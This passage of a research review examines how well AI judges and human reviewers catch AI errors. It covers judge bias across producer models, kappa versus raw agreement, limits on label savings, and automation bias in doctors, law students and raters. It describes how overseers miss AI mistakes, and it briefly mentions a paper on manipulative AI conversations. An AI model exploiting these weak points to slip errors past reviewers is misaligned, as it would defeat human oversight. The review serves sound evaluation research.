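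The reversal happened mainly because the judges rejected more of Gemma's right answers, not because they had a low catch rate. Both judges accepted 98% or 99% of Qwen's right answers but only 75% of Gemma's. The study therefore shows the danger of using the same rates for different producers, but it isn't evidence of a shared blind spot. Gemma 4 caught 44% of the errors made by its relative, Gemma 3, and 55% of Qwen's, but that difference could be due to chance.

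Fiedler recommends reporting *J* for each producer, along with the difference and its uncertainty. This would have given a clear warning in biology but not in mathematics, where the difference in *J* was small enough to be due to chance. The two models were almost equally accurate in mathematics, yet the shared correction put Gemma 5.7 or 8.9 points behind, and the intervals again excluded zero.

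### High agreement, weak judge

Developers often choose a judge by how often it agrees with people, but a judge can agree often and still catch few invalid items. In the Singapore data, about 92.5% of the feedback was valid, so a judge that accepted everything would agree with people 92.5% of the time. A judge that accepted 96% of valid items and caught 25% of invalid ones would be more useful, but it would agree only 90.7% of the time.

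*Cohen's kappa*, κ, is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that two graders achieve. It has the same formula as the similarity measure from Goel and colleagues. Chance agreement is how often the graders would agree if each kept its pass rate but they graded independently. For the judge that accepts everything, chance agreement equals the observed agreement, so κ is 0. For the other judge, chance agreement is 87.8% and κ is 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement.

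In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) calculated agreement with the labels and κ for 21 judges on three benchmarks. On JudgeBench, which tests whether judges can recognise objectively correct answers, GPT-4o agreed with the labels 66.7% of the time but had a κ of only 0.31. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed 95.6% of the time and had a κ of 0.88.

In the paper's headline result, raw agreement exceeded κ by 34 to 41 points on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons. Chance agreement does not explain most of this gap. With the paper's chance level of one-third, the best judge's 84.9% agreement would give a κ of 0.77, but the reported κ is 0.51. The likely reason is that the agreement figure leaves out comparisons that people called a tie, while κ includes them.

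A consistent checker isn't necessarily accurate either. Qwen 3 8B almost always gave the same verdict when Norman and colleagues repeated a question, but it chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time, even though every pair appeared in both orders.

Kappa is a single number, so it can't show which producer's errors a judge misses. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a judge can agree with the trusted labels 85% of the time and still put a model's score as much as 15 points too high or too low. Unless more is known about its errors, the judge can reliably rank two models only if they are more than 30 points apart.

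Where human graders disagree, perfect agreement with one label per item may be the wrong target for a checker. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) proposes grouping items by how much people agree on them, then comparing the checker in each group with a person whose ratings are left out of the reference.

### Does the judge save any labels?

A developer with 200 trusted labels could use them to measure the judge's error rates, or to grade 200 of the producer's outputs and ignore the judge. The second option is often better.

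Lee and colleagues calculate the uncertainty of a corrected score. If judge verdicts are so cheap that their number is effectively unlimited, then

variance of the corrected score = [(1 − θ)² *c*(1 − *c*)/*m*_w + θ² *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*_r] / (*c* + *s* − 1)²

where *m*_w and *m*_r are the numbers of wrong and right outputs in the labelled set. In one of their examples, about 200 labels are enough for a 95% interval less than 10 points wide, with a judge that accepts 90% of right answers and catches 70% of wrong ones. But that judge passes 30% of the outputs in the example, exactly what it would pass if they were all wrong. The estimated accuracy is therefore zero, and the interval can extend only upwards. For a model that is right half the time, the same 200 labels give a margin of about 9 points either way. Grading 200 outputs directly gives about 7.

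Lee and colleagues make the same comparison for seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies. For every judge, spending the labels on direct grading would have given a more precise result than using them to correct the judge. On an easier benchmark, correcting GPT-4.1-mini was more precise than direct grading. If a judge is equally good at recognising right and wrong answers, correcting it is more precise only if it is right at least 85% of the time.

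The classical correction uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates. If the labelled outputs are a random sample of the producer's work, they are also direct evidence of the producer's accuracy. Prediction-powered inference uses both kinds of information. The table shows roughly how many labels it takes to estimate the accuracy of a model that is right 60% of the time to within 5 percentage points, given unlimited judge verdicts. Direct grading, which doesn't use the judge, takes about 370 labels.

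| Right answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | Classical correction | Best use of labels and verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 25% | 3,050 | 330 |
| 90% | 70% | 560 | 230 |
| 95% | 95% | 90 | 70 |

The first judge, which resembles those in Singapore, reduces the number of labels needed by about a tenth at most. The classical correction could still save work if the developer measured the judge's error rates once and reused them for many producers, but shared blind spots make that reuse unsafe.

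### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner and colleagues prove a general limit on the saving. Let ρ be the correlation between the trusted labels and the judge's verdicts on a producer's outputs. However many verdicts the judge supplies, it cannot stretch the labels by more than a factor of

1 / (1 − ρ²)

They then show that ρ² is at most one half if the judge agrees with the trusted labels at least half the time but no more often than the producer is right. The factor is then at most two, so the judge can replace at most half of the labels.

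For example, if a producer gets 90 of 100 outputs right and the judge gives 10 wrong verdicts, the judge helps most when it rejects all 10 wrong outputs and 10 right ones. The 80 passed outputs then need no further grading, but people still have to grade some of the rejected ones, because each is equally likely to be right or wrong. This cuts the number of labels needed by a factor of 1.8. The judge helps least when it passes all 10 wrong outputs, because it has then accepted everything and saves no labels, even though it still agrees with people 90% of the time. Shared blind spots push a judge towards this least helpful case.

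The proof assumes that outputs and verdicts are either right or wrong, that people label a random sample, and that the estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average. It also treats the judge as a black box, with no model of which questions are hard for it. For judges that report a probability instead of a verdict, Dorner and colleagues prove the limit only for prediction-powered inference.

The limit does not apply when the judge is better at judging than the producer is at the task. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the producer, the maximum saving rises to a factor of four. This fits the view that checking is easier than producing. A judge trained specifically for one task might also escape the limit. Choosing which outputs to label could help as well, but in the experiments it rarely let the judge save more than half the labels when the producer was a leading model.

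In practice, the reduction in the number of trusted labels needed was usually smaller than the limit. On the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, it exceeded a factor of two only when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. But when Llama 3.1 405B supplied probabilities, the factor was slightly above two for a model about five points less accurate than the judge. The theorem depends only on how the judge compares with the model it judges, and both are stronger today.

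### Enough labels to compare two models

A developer choosing between two models has to measure the gap between their scores, which takes more labels than measuring one score. The table shows how many outputs from each model people would have to grade for an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 95% confidence level. The last column shows half that number, because a judge no better than the models could reduce the labels needed by at most half.

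| True accuracies | Direct grading, per model | With the largest possible saving |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 70% | 350 | 175 |
| 65% and 70% | 1,370 | 690 |
| 68% and 70% | 8,400 | 4,200 |

These figures assume that the models answer different questions. Giving both models the same questions reduces the number needed, because a hard question then affects both. If exactly one model is right on 30% of the questions, detecting the ten-point gap takes about 230 shared questions instead of 350 per model.

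A few hundred labels per model can be enough to detect a ten-point difference, but the differences of a point or two that often separate leading models take thousands of labels to detect, with or without a judge.

Checking whether the judge treats the two models alike also requires human grading. Distinguishing a catch rate of 25% from one of 50% takes about 55 wrong outputs from each model. If the models are right 60% and 70% of the time, people would need to grade about 140 and 180 random outputs to find that many. If both are right 95% of the time, people would need to grade about 1,100 from each, and those grades alone would usually reveal a 2.6-point gap in the models' accuracy.

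## Does human review supply the missing independence?

People usually supply the trusted labels that correct a biased checker, and they are the usual last resort when every available model might share a mistake. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) measured how much human mistakes differ from models' mistakes in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. They recruited 416 people through Prolific, an online service for research participants, to answer 3,957 questions from eight datasets. Some questions asked whether an AI agent's plan was dangerous or whether a model was lying, and others tested facts or reasoning. At least three people answered each question, and the researchers counted the most common answer as the human one.

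Without help, people answered 62.5% of questions correctly and Claude Sonnet answered 65.3% correctly. Both were wrong on 22.0%, compared with the 13.0% expected if their errors were independent. But the correlation between human and model errors was 0.41, lower than the 0.60 between Sonnet's and Gemini's errors. By the formula for effective votes, a human answer and a model's answer together equal about 1.4 independent opinions, and the two models' answers equal about 1.25. People are therefore more independent of a model than another model is, at least until they see its answer.

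### When the reviewer gets help

Shi and colleagues tested two ways for AI models to help people answer questions. In the first, Sonnet suggested three answers in random order, each with a short reason. In the second, Gemini split the question into smaller ones, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the person. Overall accuracy hardly changed, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with the suggestions and 64.5% with the smaller questions.

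On questions that Sonnet got wrong, however, human accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with its suggestions. On questions that Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. On questions that the models got right, it rose by 7.3 and 11.5 percentage points. For every 1,000 questions, Sonnet's figures work out as follows:

| | Sonnet right (653) | Sonnet wrong (347) | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People right without help | 498 | 127 | 625 |
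| People right with suggestions | 546 | 71 | 617 |

People gained 48 right answers that Sonnet already had and lost 56 of the 127 that could have corrected it. The average hides this because the gains and losses nearly cancel. If the model is right on a share *a* of questions, and help adds *g* points to human accuracy on those and takes *l* points off on the others, then

change in overall accuracy = *ag* − (1 − *a*)*l*

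With Sonnet's figures, help raises the average only if the model is right on more than 69% of questions. A more accurate model would raise the average even if people got no better at catching its errors.

The wrong suggestions seem to have been persuasive in themselves. On questions about lying, Sonnet's preferred answer was sometimes wrong while another of its suggestions was right. In those cases, people who chose a suggestion picked the right one only 11% of the time, although they couldn't see which one Sonnet preferred. Help also made people miss more of the unsafe plans. They recognised 89.7% unaided, but 81.2% with suggestions and 84.9% with the smaller questions.

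Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational. They collected each condition in a separate study and have no record of assigning people at random. Only 11 people gave the unaided answers about agents' plans, so a few careful reviewers could account for some of that difference. The assistants also couldn't search the web, although the models they were compared with could on two of the datasets.

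An earlier study, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), found less harm. The researchers showed people GPT-5-mini's two likeliest answers to questions on which it was least confident. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller rise could be due to chance. Without help, people answered only 28.4% of these questions correctly, so they had few correct answers to lose.

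### Court filings

When a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit, a court can grant the other side a default judgment, but staff must first check that the filing meets the legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 66 law students to review debt cases with or without an AI assistant. For each requirement, the assistant recommended "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and quoted passages that a program had located in the case file. Students with the assistant were 5.3 points more accurate and 25.9% faster.

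The task differed from most in the Prolific study. Each question was narrow, such as whether the complaint gave the date of the last payment. Students could check the cited page, and California law determined what counted as enough. These features plausibly made the assistant's mistakes easier to catch, but Worledge and colleagues didn't vary them, so the experiment can't show which ones mattered.

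The assistant was also right on about 93% of requirements, far more often than Sonnet was on its questions. If the students had responded to right and wrong advice as people responded to Sonnet's, the formula predicts they would have gained 5.7 points, close to the observed gain. The better result in court therefore doesn't show that these reviewers were harder to mislead. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but Worledge and colleagues still found some over-reliance across the requirements.

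Roughly nine-tenths of the improvement came from rejecting fewer valid filings. The published rates imply that unaided students found 67 of 89 defects and assisted students found 75, while assisted students made about 75 fewer errors in total. Fewer false rejections are useful to a busy court, but they are weaker evidence that help makes people better at finding defects.

### Planting errors to measure attention

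*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 US survey in which about 75% of respondents said they check AI output at least some of the time. Their answers can't show how many mistakes they catch, which researchers can measure by planting errors in the output.

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) had twelve people with teaching experience rate twelve teaching videos, first alone and then with an AI judge's scores and reasons. The researchers had replaced some of the scores with false ones, at least two points off on a five-point scale. The raters objected to the 26 valid planted errors 44% of the time, and to sound scores 10% of the time. They caught 55% of the errors that were four points off but only 29% of those two points off.

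The experts changed their own ratings in only 21% of cases where the AI's score was false and 17% where it was sound. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad score without revising their own. But an expert who has already rated the video independently has no reason to revise after spotting a false score, so the reluctance to change is a problem mainly when the AI's score is sound.

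Doctors trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial in Pakistan, doctors could consult ChatGPT about invented cases. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, there were 44 doctors, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on AI. One group received advice with serious errors in three of six cases. The newsletter AI-Rx reports that this group scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the group given error-free advice. If the errors affected only those three cases, scores on them were about 23 percentage points lower.

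Experience only partly protects human reviewers from being misled by wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with simulated AI advice. When the advice was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

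An organisation could measure the share of errors its reviewers catch by planting errors in routine work, if the planted errors resemble the producer's real ones. Measurement would not by itself make reviewers more attentive. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which doctors scored higher when they were shown ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings from three models of other families. But the errors in this trial were also planted, and a mistake that all three models shared with ChatGPT could get a green light.

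### Deciding before seeing the machine's view

Another remedy is to make reviewers commit to a judgement first. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative AI conversations, summarises mixed results from earlier work. In one-off decisions, measures of this kind reduced over-reliance more reliably than explanations did. But three of them failed in a study where 373 participants judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

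In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested with 70 clinicians whether it mattered if the AI or the clinician gave the first opinion. Diagnostic accuracy was 85% when the AI went first, 82% when the clinician did, and 75% with traditional resources. Going first gave the clinicians no visible advantage.

The order also affected the AI, even though it had instructions to reason independently. When it went second, its output fully overlapped with the clinician's three diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases, against 3% when it went first, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*. To get two separate opinions, a hospital would have to keep the clinician and the AI from seeing each other's diagnoses until both had finished.

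A system can also withhold the AI's prediction from reviewers only when the AI's confidence is low. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with hospital clinicians and found that it reduced the harm from wrong advice but increased false negatives.

### Showing evidence instead of a verdict

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to check the accuracy of AI-written sentences while seeing different parts of an AI checker's output. They focused on 280 sentences the AI was unsure about. Showing people search results and quotations, without the AI's reasoning or verdict, raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI's verdict was right. Where the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 64.0%, compared with 61.5% unaided, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding the reasoning and verdict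 raised accuracy to 86% where the AI was right, but made people significantly less accurate than unaided reviewers where it was wrong.

This is the best evidence for any of the remedies, but the benefit didn't last. In a later round, the same pool of raters had become better at the task. Quotations no longer helped them, and a full display with the AI's verdict and confidence made them less accurate than they were when working alone.

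An assistant can also set out arguments for and against several answers. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised experiment in which people reported illegal posts and chose the law that applied. When the AI was wrong, 74.0% of those who saw arguments on both sides chose correctly, compared with 46.0% of those who saw a single recommendation. When the AI was right, the figures were 82.0% and 86.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. If these figures are taken at face value, showing arguments leads to more correct choices overall when the AI is wrong more than about 14% of the time. People who saw arguments also took longer, with a median of 236 seconds per decision compared with 204.

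### Work the reviewer could not have done

All these remedies require a reviewer who can recognise a mistake. One of the teaching videos in *EduPanel* placed DNA replication at the wrong stage of cell division. The AI judge flagged the error, but all twelve experts accepted the explanation, and one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. Dong and colleagues excluded planted errors that required outside knowledge to detect, so the catch rate for mistakes like this one is probably below 44%.

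Independence helps little when the questions are too hard for human reviewers. On a set of very hard academic questions in Xu and colleagues' study, the most common human answer was right 12.5% of the time. A reviewer with a separate employer and budget would find them just as hard.

People can check some work they could never have produced. For example, they read the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis and left Lean to check the proof. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments, with a total of 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking took less effort than solving the task. An assistant is therefore most likely to help if it gives the reviewer something easier to check than the original work, such as a quotation to compare with its source or a test to run.

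### A trial of assistance

A trial could use the court cases to find out when the assistant's help works. Researchers would randomly assign reviewers to work alone, to see the assistant's verdict and reasons, to see only its quotations, or to record their own verdict before seeing the assistant's. Half of each group would answer narrow questions about individual requirements, and the other half would decide whether the court should grant the judgment. Because the files and the assistant would be the same throughout, the trial could separate the effect of narrow questions from the effect of cited evidence.

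The researchers would report accuracy separately for right and wrong advice, as *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) recommends. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes a common alternative, counting how often people switch from their first answer to the AI's. That wouldn't work for every group here, because asking for a first answer is one of the remedies being tested.

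The trial should use the assistant's real errors at their usual frequency, since reviewers who see an error in every second case may stay unusually alert. The trial must therefore be large. Detecting a fall from 36.7% to 20.6% takes about 120 judgements per group on cases where the assistant is wrong. If the assistant is wrong 7% of the time, each group needs about 1,700 judgements in total, and more if each reviewer makes many of them. The researchers should also retest the same reviewers after several weeks of practice, because help that works for beginners may be useless or harmful once they have more experience.
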